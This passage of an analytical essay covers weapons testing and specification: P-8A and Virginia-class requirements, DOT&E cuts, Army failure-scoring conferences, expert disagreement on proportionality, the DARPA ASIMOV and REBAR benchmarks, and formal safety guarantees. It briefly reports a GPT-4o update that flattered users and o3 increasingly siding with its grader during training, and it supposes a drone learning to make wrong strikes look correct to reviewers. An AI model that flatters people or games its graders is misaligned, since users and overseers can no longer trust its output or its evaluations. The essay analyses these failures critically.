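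The P-8A had become less available than it was in 2013, mainly because spare parts were short. Units deployed abroad still reported high readiness when they had priority for parts and maintenance, but this often left other bases with fewer working aircraft, and crews there took more parts from one aircraft to repair another. An official who looked only at the deployed units would have overestimated the readiness of the whole fleet. Part of the shortage arose because the Navy's supply command relied on another proxy, ordering some parts according to engineering predictions instead of the failures squadrons were seeing.

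### The Virginia-class submarine

The Virginia class replaced the Los Angeles class, the Navy's older attack submarines. In a briefing on the value of operational testing, DOT&E (2014) reported that the Virginia had missed some of its classified KPP thresholds and fallen short of the required performance in some missions. But it had matched or beaten the Los Angeles class in every mission area, and it was harder to detect. DOT&E judged it effective and suitable, and warned that evaluating it by threshold requirements alone would have been misleading.

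The two standards are easy to compare. For each mission i, let v be the Virginia's performance, l the older submarine's and t the threshold. The written requirements demand

vᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i

while a good replacement needs only

vᵢ ≥ lᵢ for every i, with a real improvement somewhere

The standards disagree whenever the new submarine does at least as well as the old one but misses a threshold. If the Navy had refused to accept the Virginia until it met every threshold, crews would have kept using submarines that were no better at any mission and easier to find.

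This makes the Virginia a false fail if the Navy is deciding whether to replace its old submarines. The shortfalls were still real. DOT&E's *SSN 774 Virginia Class Submarine*, written after the main operational test ended in 2009, found the submarine effective for missile strikes, avoiding minefields and, in most scenarios, attacking ships. It was not effective at hunting submarines in harsh acoustic conditions or against newer threats. A comparison with the Los Angeles class would hide any weakness the two share, just as Lee's side-by-side tests of collision warning systems discarded encounters in which both systems failed.

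Some of the requirements may have been impossible to meet. A year later, DOT&E doubted that any passive sonar (one that only listens), using existing or planned technology, could work in all environments or against quiet submarines. A threshold that no design can reach can't be used to distinguish good submarines from bad ones. Because the thresholds are classified, outsiders can't tell how far the Virginia fell short or whether impossible requirements were the reason.

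The favorable verdict also rested on incomplete testing, because Navy security rules barred the Virginia from exercising with foreign diesel-electric submarines, the main threat it was supposed to face. Testers estimated its ability to find them partly from trials of similar sonar on Los Angeles-class submarines. DOT&E still described the later Block III version's capability against diesel submarines as unknown. That version also missed a requirement for keeping track of its surroundings in heavy shipping traffic, but DOT&E's *SSN 774 Virginia-Class Submarine* cites a July 2019 report that found it operationally effective.

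A mission-level requirement is not automatically better than a technical one, because it can be impractical to test. One of the submarine's requirements set a probability of staying hidden during special operations missions, which was close to what the Navy cared about. DOT&E concluded that testing could not reasonably measure this probability and left the requirement out of its assessment. Because each mission gives only a yes-or-no result, testers would need 59 missions in a row without a detection to establish with 95 percent confidence that the submarine stays hidden on at least 95 percent of missions.

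Gilmore preferred continuous measurements, such as the distance at which an enemy first detects the submarine. He estimated that using them instead of pass-or-fail results can cut the size of a test by at least half, for much the same reason that robustness helps a falsifier. But detection distance is again a proxy, and someone has to decide what distance is acceptable.

### The Sergeant York

Comparison with existing weapons also helped end the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it in August 1985, after operational tests that spring. He concluded that it improved too little on the Army's existing air defenses to justify the additional cost, and Soviet helicopters could by then fire missiles from beyond its range. Popular accounts add that its radar mistook a latrine fan for a target and that testers faked hits by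 blowing up drones remotely. These stories come from press reports and critics, not from the findings behind the cancellation. An August 2026 letter from two members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), lists the gun's test failures among the scandals that led Congress to create DOT&E in 1983. If so, those were earlier failures, because the tests that ended the program took place in 1985.

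### Thresholds as a minimum, and the cost of going further

A defender of KPPs can reply that nobody meant them to be sufficient. They set a minimum and give the contractor advance notice of what the government will check, and operational testing exists to examine everything else. On this view, the P-8A shows the system working, because the thresholds covered the airframe and operational testing revealed the weaknesses in the mission equipment.

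Gilmore partly agreed. He called the P-8A's supporting requirements necessary, "but not nearly sufficient", and treated checking them as one part of an operational test. He objected to how officials used them. Compliance with thresholds typically drives program reviews throughout development, while the operational test comes near the end. Until then, the thresholds may be the only measure available, so the Pentagon could spend years making decisions by a standard that left out the main reason for buying the aircraft.

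Testing beyond the written requirements quickly multiplies the conditions to cover. Gilmore's remedy was design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing which conditions to test. Suppose a submarine hunt has four factors with two settings each: a noisy or quiet submarine, calm or rough water, day or night, and an experienced or new crew. That makes 16 combinations. Testers can instead fly eight, chosen so that every setting appears four times and no two factors always change together. All eight flights then help to estimate the effect of each factor, but some joint effects become impossible to separate. For example, the testers might not be able to tell whether quiet submarines are especially hard to find in rough water or new crews do especially badly at night.

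This method reduces the number of trials, but someone still has to think of the four factors. A falsifier instead searches for the worst case and reveals little about typical performance. A weapons tester would want both methods, because a rare attack on the wrong people can matter more than average performance.

Realistic trials can also need expensive equipment. To test how well ships defend themselves at close range, the Navy fires missiles at a remotely controlled ship, since nobody can safely be on board. Gilmore wrote that these tests had revealed critical problems the Navy would not otherwise have found, and that simulations had failed to reproduce many of the results. The Navy and DOT&E still disagreed about whether testing a new destroyer required such a ship. A presentation from NDIA, a defense industry association, lists this dispute and one over a new aircraft carrier, whose managers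 wanted to postpone a test with underwater explosions for budget reasons.

GAO once reviewed this kind of dispute, found significant ones in 42 programs, and studied ten of those programs in depth. In all ten, it found that the test office's concerns were valid and substantive. Only a few of the ten involved considerable costs or delays. Military officials still thought the office had sometimes pushed testing too far. The review suggests that testers' demands cause less delay than their critics believe, though it covers only disputes, not the overall cost of operational testing.

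The effects of DOT&E's discretion in choosing a standard are harder to assess. DOT&E compared the Virginia mainly with its predecessor, but it also judged the P-8A against the Navy's plan for using it. Both had trouble with the most difficult submarines. If DOT&E had judged the P-8A mainly against its own predecessor, the P-3C, the lack of a broad-area search system would still have counted against it, because the P-3C had one, but some of its other weaknesses might not have. DOT&E explained its reasons and reported results for each mission, so readers could judge for themselves. Even so, a contractor can design to a threshold but not to a standard that the tester chooses afterwards. This discretion also makes the test difficult to game.

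### The test office since 2025

An evaluation like this needs enough independent people who know the weapon. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says that an internal review found redundant and nonessential functions, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a missile defense system, partly triggered the decision.

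Counts of the staff before the cuts vary. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports 94 people, 82 of them civilians. The congressional letter cites 126 authorized civilian positions. The table below adds up the figures for each part of the office in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts | January 2026 |
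|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, some in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months after the Pentagon ended a support contract. The staff were judging their own workload, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a flaw the old office would have caught.

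As of February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programs in the "middle tier of acquisition", the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Staff worried that the armed services could use this track to avoid some operational tests.

By July 31, 2026, the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website, including those on the P-8A and the Virginia. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. In their letter, they point out that the law requires an unclassified version of each report, and that the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office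 to do its work. The loss matters for specifications as well as for oversight, because the office's published results from crews flying the missions allowed Gilmore to show that the P-8A's thresholds were inadequate.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon has a serious argument for moving faster. GAO reported in December 2025 that 79 major programs were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in a 2019 review. A weapon that arrives 12 years late may be worse than an imperfect one that arrives now, because soldiers keep using the old equipment while they wait. The comparison of the Virginia with its predecessor suggests the same.

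Program managers often cite problems found in tests as a reason for delay. GAO does not put most of the blame on testing, because it traces many of these problems to unrealistic plans that the tests expose. It recommended involving testers earlier, testing repeatedly during development and asking users for feedback throughout. The department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

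GAO also describes a Pentagon proposal to shift requirements from separate key performance parameters to "system behaviors", which testers would evaluate continuously in a model of the mission. This might have helped with the P-8A, because finding and tracking a submarine is a behavior, unlike carrying sonobuoys a certain distance. However, someone would have to define the desired behavior well enough for a simulator to detect it. The proposal was not yet policy when GAO reported.

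In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy under the department's new name, the Department of War. It argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment." The strategy counts testing and certification among possible "blockers" and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute. The Department of War (2026) says the military should put AI in operators' hands, collect feedback "within days not years" and update it faster than an enemy can adapt. Hegseth said in a speech that month that the department now treated barriers in testing as operational risks (Air University, *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

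Like operational testing, feedback from operators can reveal what a requirements document left out. Such feedback works best when mistakes are visible and easy to reverse. An operator may never learn that a strike killed the wrong people, the way a clerk would notice that a program had lost a form.

The board can't waive the requirement that DOT&E approve operational test plans for major programs, because Congress set it. The board may be able to waive Directive 3000.09's testing rules for autonomous weapons, because the directive is department policy, although the strategy doesn't mention those rules.

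The strategy's new measures of success are open to Goodhart's law. The department's AI office must track each project's deployment speed, use and effect on missions, and funding will depend mainly on the last two. A manager can raise use by making staff open a program every morning. Mission effect is a much better measure, but the strategy leaves the AI office to define it. Under the strategy, the newest commercial models should also enter service within 30 days of their public release. Kane and Chaudhry say the removal of many old barriers was overdue, but argue that such a short evaluation could defeat its purpose, because operators will avoid a model whose failures nobody has identified. They also report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations.

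GAO's October 2026 review surveyed ten officials, each responsible for one AI project, about six "responsible AI" tenets the department adopted in 2021. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and six had identified risks in operational use.

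Ten projects are too few to represent the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which are nonbinding guidance. "Not aligned" could mean either that the requirements conflict with the tenets or that they leave them out. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes the four answers as meaning that no requirements matched the tenets, which suggests omission. If so, a project could meet all its requirements even if nobody had checked whether its operators could monitor it or trust its output.

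## Army scoring conferences and expert disagreement about lawful harm

A reliability threshold might require a cannon to fire 1,000 rounds on average between failures. To check this, testers divide the number of rounds fired by the number of failures, but they first have to decide which mishaps count as failures, because a jam can be caused by a careless crew rather than a bad design. The US Army has written rules for this decision, and cases the rules don't settle go to a meeting called a scoring conference. A similar panel could judge engagements by an autonomous weapon if its members could agree on which ones were wrong.

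### The questions for a broken cannon

MIL-C-45975B, an Army specification for a cannon, requires testers to answer a series of questions about each malfunction. The table paraphrases the questions from Integrated Publishing's *Definitions* and *Scoring Criteria*, which reproduce parts of the specification. If the answer to any question from Step 2 to Step 9 is "yes", the testers do not charge a failure.

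| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| 2 | Was this a scheduled replacement of a part that had not yet failed? |
| 3 | Did it happen because someone did not follow the manuals? |
| 4 | Did it result from abuse, unrealistic operating conditions or an accident? |
| 5 | Did inspectors find it in the first technical inspection, or catch it developing in the last one? |
| 6 | Was it a developing fault that someone corrected during scheduled maintenance? |
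| 7 | Did another failure cause it? |
| 8 | Was it free of serious hazard, with acceptable performance and every mode of operation still available? |
| 9 | Could the crew fix it within five minutes, using their own controls, tools and parts? |
| 10 | If the case is still in doubt after a check against the written criteria, send it to a conference of user, developer and tester. |

Integrated Publishing's *Failure scoring Procedure* has nearly identical steps from another specification, MIL-C-45978A, so the Army seems to have used them as a template.

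The excuses resemble the exceptions that engineers write for self-driving cars. A gun breaking because someone drove a truck into it isn't evidence of a design flaw, just as a pedestrian walking into a parked car isn't evidence of a flaw in the car. But every excuse can only lower the failure count, and some depend on terms that require judgment, such as "abuse" and "unrealistic".

The five-minute rule is precise, but it doesn't count short jams as failures, however often they occur. Suppose a gun jams every 20 rounds and the crew needs four minutes to clear each jam. In a test of 3,000 rounds, it jams 150 times and the crew spends ten hours clearing it. The testers charge no failures, though a crew under fire would consider those jams failures.

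If the steps are read literally, their order creates a second gap. Under Step 8, scorers do not excuse a malfunction that seriously endangers the crew, but they then move to Step 9, where they do excuse it if the crew can fix the gun in time. The Army has other safety rules that should catch such a gun, but the gun's reliability figure would not show the danger.

### One incident, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a crew is firing in a dusty wind when the breechblock, which seals the rear of the barrel, will not close. They clean out the grit and resume firing after six minutes. Under the manual, they were supposed to clean the breech "after heavy firing", and they had fired 60 rounds since the last cleaning.

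Steps 2, 5, 6 and 7 don't apply. Step 8 doesn't excuse the jam because the gun could not fire, and the specification lists a breechblock that won't close as a typical failure. Step 9 doesn't excuse it either, because the repair took a minute too long.

That leaves Steps 3 and 4. If 60 rounds is heavy firing, the crew ignored the manual and the jam doesn't count. But under the specification, failures caused by unclear instructions do count, and "heavy" is unclear. The jam also doesn't count if the conditions were unrealistic, but the written criteria don't define how much dust is realistic, so the case goes to the conference.

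Suppose the gun has to average 1,000 rounds between failures, and the testers have already charged three failures in 3,000 rounds. The gun passes if the conference excuses the jam, but charging it lowers the average from 1,000 to 750 and the gun fails. The evidence about the gun is hardly different in the two cases, because if failures occur at random, a gun whose true average is 1,000 will have four or more failures in about 35 percent of 3,000-round tests.

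### Who decides, and how failures leave the count

The Army still calls its written rules "failure definition and scoring criteria". At the scoring conference, the user represents the soldiers who will operate the weapon, and the tester represents the people who ran the trial. The developer, in Army usage, is normally the program office that manages the purchase. The cannon's procedure names these three parties but sets no voting rule.

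The appendix to another older specification, MIL-T-62531, states that it is "not possible to have hard rules for evaluating all incidents". Integrated Publishing's *System Failure Definition/Scoring Criteria* reproduces that appendix, which also has conference members review earlier scoring after engineers modify a part. The members can delete a failure from the count if they reach consensus that the modification is satisfactory and would have prevented the failure or substantially reduced its rate.

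Requiring consensus is a real safeguard because it lets any party veto a deletion. But these reviews happen after repairs, so they give members an occasion to remove failures but not to add back incidents they wrongly excused.

The rule also gives full credit for a partial fix. Suppose a latch breaks twice in 3,000 rounds, and a stronger latch cuts the rate of breakage by 70 percent. Engineers should expect 0.6 breakages in another 3,000 rounds, but the adjusted count is zero. A more careful conference would count 0.6 failures or wait for a new test, since repeated testing tends to select for superficial repairs that merely look convincing.

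### Incentives in the scoring

Each party has something at stake. A program office wants its program to survive. The soldiers' representative may want the weapon soon but will have to live with its faults. The contractor has the most money at stake and may have some influence even without a seat.

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) reproduces contract language that a Pentagon working group recommended in 2008. The contractor "shall understand the failure definition and scoring criteria" and develop the system to meet its reliability requirements when testers apply them. It must also hold technical discussions with the customer on topics including how to classify failure modes. Telling a company in advance how the government will score its product is fair and helps engineers fix the right problems. It also makes the scoring criteria a target, which a contractor could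 meet by making a jam rarer or by making it possible to clear in four minutes, and the second may be cheaper.

Operational test results offer indirect evidence that program managers receive favorable numbers beforehand. According to the National Research Council, annual reports from 2006 to 2011 showed that a large share of systems, often as high as half, missed their required reliability in operational tests. Lenient scoring or easier conditions in earlier tests could produce this pattern, but the council's account mostly supports another explanation, that managers often went ahead despite a warning. Many systems entered operational testing without ever having demonstrated the required reliability. To isolate the effect of incentives, the Army could give the same incident reports to two panels, one with the program office and one without, and compare their counts.

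The main safeguards are written criteria, a mixed panel and distance from the contractor. Section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code bars the contractor's employees from the operational test of a major program, except in jobs they would also do in combat. It also bars companies that helped develop a system from setting the criteria for evaluating it in that test. These rules address the most obvious conflict of interest, but the program office still has an interest in a good result.

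### Human ratings as an oracle

Developers of language models also use human judges where they can't write a formula. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a number r, usually so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 70 percent of the judgments favor A, the reward for A exceeds that for B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training then pushes the language model toward answers with high rewards.

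That number doesn't show how much raters disagree. It is the same whether every rater leans slightly toward A or 70 percent strongly prefer A and the other 30 percent find it unacceptable. A scoring conference that records only "no failure" loses the same information, though it could easily record who dissented and why.

Raters can also reward the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed its changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had rightly felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI based its decision to release the update on its standard evaluations, which looked good, and a small trial in which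 users liked the model.

Army scoring conferences face less optimization pressure than the graders used to train language models. A cannon can't learn which results a conference will score well, and its developer gets only a few attempts. A language model gets an enormous number of attempts during training, and Højmark's team saw o3 increasingly side with its grader as training went on.

Repairs to an autonomous weapon can also mislead the panel that reviews them. Officers who watch replays from the drone's own camera will tend to approve strikes on anything that looks like a target from that angle. If engineers keep only the approved repairs, they will end up with a drone whose mistakes look like correct strikes on camera.

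Panels are also slow. At ten minutes a run, judging 10,000 simulated engagements would take about 42 working weeks. A tester will therefore show the panel only a sample, or train a program to predict its verdicts. If she trains a predictor, a falsifier will search for errors in it as readily as for errors in the weapon.

### Whether experts agree about civilian harm

The members of a scoring conference may quarrel over a jam, but they all know that a gun is supposed to fire. A panel on unintended engagements would have to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The law of war forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. This is the principle of proportionality, and a tester could write it as

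harm(x) ≤ c × value(x)

where value(x) is the military value of the target and c converts military value into a number of permitted casualties. The law doesn't supply c.

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested whether experts could apply the principle consistently. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts in law, moral philosophy and war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

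The researchers checked whether the answers were close together, whether they varied with factors that should matter, and whether bias affected them. Unlike the laypeople, the academics and the officers did well at taking the relevant factors into account and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group of experts came reasonably close to agreeing on the answers.

The level of agreement also differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Statman told the institute that Israeli officers were far less tolerant than their "international counterparts", but the only other officers in the study were American, so his claim is too broad. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the researchers had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient c, but "nobody can actually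 say what this number should be".

This disagreement matters for testing because a panel has to combine its members' answers. Suppose five officers would accept at most 0, 2, 5, 15 and 40 civilian deaths in the same attack. The median limit is 5 and the mean is 12.4. An attack with an expected toll of 8 exceeds the median limit but not the mean, and only two of the five officers would approve it. Whoever chooses how to combine the answers therefore decides whether the attack is acceptable, probably before anyone has seen the case.

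The study is a limited guide to what a real panel would do, because two written scenarios can't cover much of war and survey respondents don't discuss the case with one another or consult a legal adviser. A commander can also impose agreement by ordering a fixed limit in advance. Officers who apply that limit will agree far more often, which makes the test repeatable, but their agreement shows that they can follow the order and is little evidence that the limit is right.

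The experts' success on the sensitivity criterion is more useful to a tester than it may seem. If they agree about which factors matter, she can test comparisons without knowing c. Suppose a weapon refuses to attack y because of the expected civilian harm. It should then also refuse to attack x whenever

value(x) ≤ value(y) and harm(x) ≥ harm(y)

A weapon that spares a command post next to three civilians but bombs a supply truck next to ten has made an error that nearly all judges should recognize, even if they disagree about how much civilian harm is lawful. Testing for this error still requires estimates of military value and civilian harm, but for many pairs of targets only the order of those estimates matters. A weapon that consistently allowed far too much harm could pass this test, so the test can't replace a limit on harm.

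Another option is to separate the clear violations from the disputed ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) does this for language models that make military decisions in a simulated multi-agent, multi-turn conflict. It counts strikes on civilian targets as breaches and puts strikes that require a proportionality judgment in a separate "grey zone". The breach count can serve as an oracle, while the grey-zone strikes are cases for people to debate. A developer who trained a system to reduce the grey-zone count would be taking one side in a real disagreement.

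*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, draws a more radical conclusion. It argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and proposes viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, which puts the decision-maker's character ahead of any rule or calculation. This approach may help in educating officers, but it doesn't give testers anything to measure in a drone.

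Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute suggests looking instead at the process before an attack and the investigation after it. Reviewers can tell from a log whether someone estimated the harm and considered another target, but not whether they did so carefully. A system that optimizes for complete paperwork will produce it whether or not that care was taken.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

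DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding an attempt to quantify such judgments. In *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), it asked for benchmarks that would measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The program does not develop weapons. Its budget request was $5 million for 2024, with $22 million to follow in 2025, according to The New Republic.

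Contractors start from the five principles the Pentagon adopted for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break each principle into attributes, then into behaviors, and finally into observables that a computer can record, such as a target's distance from people. The scores are supposed to lead to "autonomy readiness levels", modeled on the levels engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. DARPA also wants "test ports" that expose a weapon's intermediate reasoning, for cases where the outcome alone doesn't show why the weapon fired.

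The solicitation planned two phases of 12 months and set targets for the benchmarks themselves.

| Measure | What DARPA means by it | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can measure | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far its inputs can shrink while it stays effective | – | To be decided |

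Repeatability is the most troublesome of the three. In DARPA's worked example, the benchmark scores 50 similar scenarios with minor variations, and 30 receive the same score, for a repeatability of 60 percent. But identical scores can be wrong. A benchmark that put every weapon at level 3 would be perfectly repeatable by this calculation. Scores should stay the same when the variation is a different type of sensor, but they should change when it is a child stepping into the street.

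Checking whether a level is correct requires someone who already knows the right answer. DARPA gives part of this work to an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications, which reviews the scenarios and the algorithms' performance from a human point of view. The group therefore plays the role of a scoring conference. If its members disagree as widely as Statman's experts did, the program will have trouble reaching 95 percent repeatability honestly in the disputed cases, though it could easily reach that figure by excluding them.

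By December 2024 the agency had signed seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). The university is working with Arizona State University (UNSW, 2025). The program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said nobody knew whether it was possible. Two full phases starting in December 2024 would end around now, in late 2026, but the program's page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, still describes the benchmarks as future work and lists no results.

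### A score that rises after a failure

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a public benchmark that probably came out of the program. It credits DARPA for funding without naming ASIMOV, but its method follows the solicitation closely. The team includes Kitware and uses Falcon, a simulator from Duality Robotics. Duality AI (2025) had announced that it was working on ASIMOV with Kitware.

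REBAR breaks the five principles into 135 observables and gives each a difficulty from 0 to 100 based on the simulated conditions. For recognizing vehicles from the air, the example factors are the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and the easiest factor sets the difficulty. A drone searching from 6,000 meters in the thickest fog, eight hours from noon, therefore faces a difficulty of only 10 if it isn't raining. The rule is meant to keep a weapon from getting credit for a hard test when part of the test was easy. But these factors measure how hard it is to see. A clear view of a commander surrounded by his family would count as easy by this table, though it is among the hardest cases for a proportionality judgment.

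When a system passes an item, it receives the item's difficulty as its score. When it fails, the item drops out, and the group's score is the lowest among the items that remain. A separate "confidence" value records the share of items passed. Diller and colleagues give this example:

| | Item of difficulty 30 | Item of difficulty 80 | Item of difficulty 50 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
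| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |

The system does worse in the second run, but its score goes up by 20 points. A reader can see the problem by looking at both columns, but training a system on the score alone will teach it to fail the easy items. Users can also adjust the difficulty tables to suit their needs, so a program office under pressure could raise its weapon's level without changing the weapon.

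The benchmark still produced a useful finding about a drone that searches for targets, such as a mobile radar, and reports them. The researchers ran the drone in 215 simulated configurations that varied its approach, the targets' concealment, and the number and closeness of civilians. It recognized objects well and usually completed its mission, but it was poor at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even in the easy configurations. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. To reach that conclusion, they needed a rule about marking targets near people, but they didn't need agreement on how many deaths are acceptable.

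### Choosing the weights

Somebody also has to combine the scores for different values. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), who work at the University of New South Wales with partial Pentagon funding, address this problem in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. They assume that acceptable measures of each ethical value already exist, and ask how a simulation should weight them when no person can review every run. People would design the measures before the simulation runs and choose among the final options afterwards.

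Their invented example ranks two scenarios by how favorable they are for using an autonomous weapon. Scenario 1 scores 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and Scenario 2 scores 8 and 10. If w is the weight on protecting forces, Scenario 1 comes first whenever

15w + 4(1 − w) > 8w + 10(1 − w)

which means whenever w is above about 0.46. Two of their methods derive the weights from the simulation data alone and give w = 0.54 and w = 0.50, so Scenario 1 wins. The third also uses an expert's expectations. It gives w = 0.07, and Scenario 2 wins.

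The methods give little weight to a measure that barely varies, because it can't help to distinguish the options. Akay and colleagues apply this to casualties, with the strange result that casualties should count for less if they remain high in every scenario. That makes sense for choosing among the available options, but a tester also needs to know when every option is unacceptable.

The third method weights a measure by how far the simulation departs from the expert's expectations, not by how important the expert considers the measure. If the expert had predicted the pattern for proportionality exactly, proportionality would have had a weight of zero.

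The researchers state their starting assumption openly and would leave unmeasurable principles to the commander. They also suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to set its own weights before deciding whether to fire. Such a weapon would pass any test that used the same weights, just as an ethical governor would pass if it shared its labels with the oracle.

### Objections to the program

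Some critics doubt that the Pentagon can recruit suitable judges. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that there were plenty of unemployed philosophers, but wondered how many would want to work for the military. If those who refuse are mostly opponents of autonomous weapons, the remaining philosophers will agree with one another more than philosophers in general do, which could make a benchmark look more repeatable than it would if the opponents had taken part.

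In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, a September 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that people should stop asking, as such projects do, how to make "instruments of violence legally compliant" and ask whether present choices are leading to a more violent future. She is criticizing military AI in general, and a test like REBAR's would still be useful for catching a drone that marks targets beside bystanders. But a benchmark can affect how many weapons there are as well as how they behave. In its solicitation, DARPA says that quantitative standards would be critical to "wider acceptance of autonomy", but the readiness levels don't measure whether that acceptance is good.

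## The proposal to rest AI safety on a formal specification

Testers cannot simulate most of the possible engagements, but a proof can cover all of them if someone has defined failure mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers whose AI systems could do great damage should have to supply such a proof, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent people in the field, are among the 17 researchers who wrote it. The paper compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

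### What the proof is relative to

A "guaranteed safe" AI system comes with three things. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that works out whether the system meets the specification in the modeled world and produces evidence that others can check.

Write π for the system's rule for choosing actions and m for the world model. The specification is a function ψ that gives each pair (π, m) a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that somebody gets hurt. The verifier calculates this number or puts a bound on it, and the system qualifies if the result is within a permitted range, for example

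ψ(π, m) ≤ 0.001

The guarantee holds only relative to ψ and m. Suppose engineers prove that a drone will never leave its assigned zone, using a model in which the wind never exceeds 15 meters per second. If the wind reaches 25 meters per second, the proof is still mathematically correct, but the engineers can't use it to predict whether the drone will stay in its zone.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

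(1 − ε)ⁿ

A hypothetical drone makes ten decisions a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a model error at each. Over a ten-hour flight it makes 360,000 decisions, and the guaranteed probability falls to 70 percent.

People are harder to model than wind, so the proposal describes a person by a set of possible behaviors, without probabilities, and requires the proof to hold for all of them. This would suit an enemy, whose tactics have no reliable probabilities. But if the set allows bystanders to run anywhere, a weapon that ever fires could meet the requirement only with an exception for unavoidable harm, like the exceptions for self-driving cars.

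Some critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and his co-authors reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers simulated testing, since a simulator is a world model too. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, people should be able to build models accurate enough to prevent them. That argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to understand only the route it uses, while the defender's model has to cover every possible route.

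### Forbidding a few clear harms

A specification can forbid something specific without covering everything people value. Dalrymple and his co-authors rank specifications on a scale whose top level covers everything humans might want in every situation, but they expect early successes from much narrower ones. Their examples include DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in one area or for a limited time. A weapon that provably cannot fire outside a zone or after a deadline would be similar.

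A system that must keep harm within set limits, such as the Pentagon's two thresholds for unintended engagements, is also less likely to exploit flaws in its specification than one that maximizes an open-ended reward. The proposal therefore requires specifications to be bounded.

A specification can also be deliberately too strict. A rule against firing within 500 meters of anyone outside the target would prevent most harm to bystanders without requiring anyone to define acceptable harm. But it would also forbid many lawful attacks, and the proof that the weapon follows the rule would depend on a model of how often its sensors miss a person.

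The argument for forbidding clear harms is less convincing when the specification contains the word "harm" itself. Dalrymple and his co-authors call the word vague and offer a definition as a starting point. They give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome whose utility is below some default level and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

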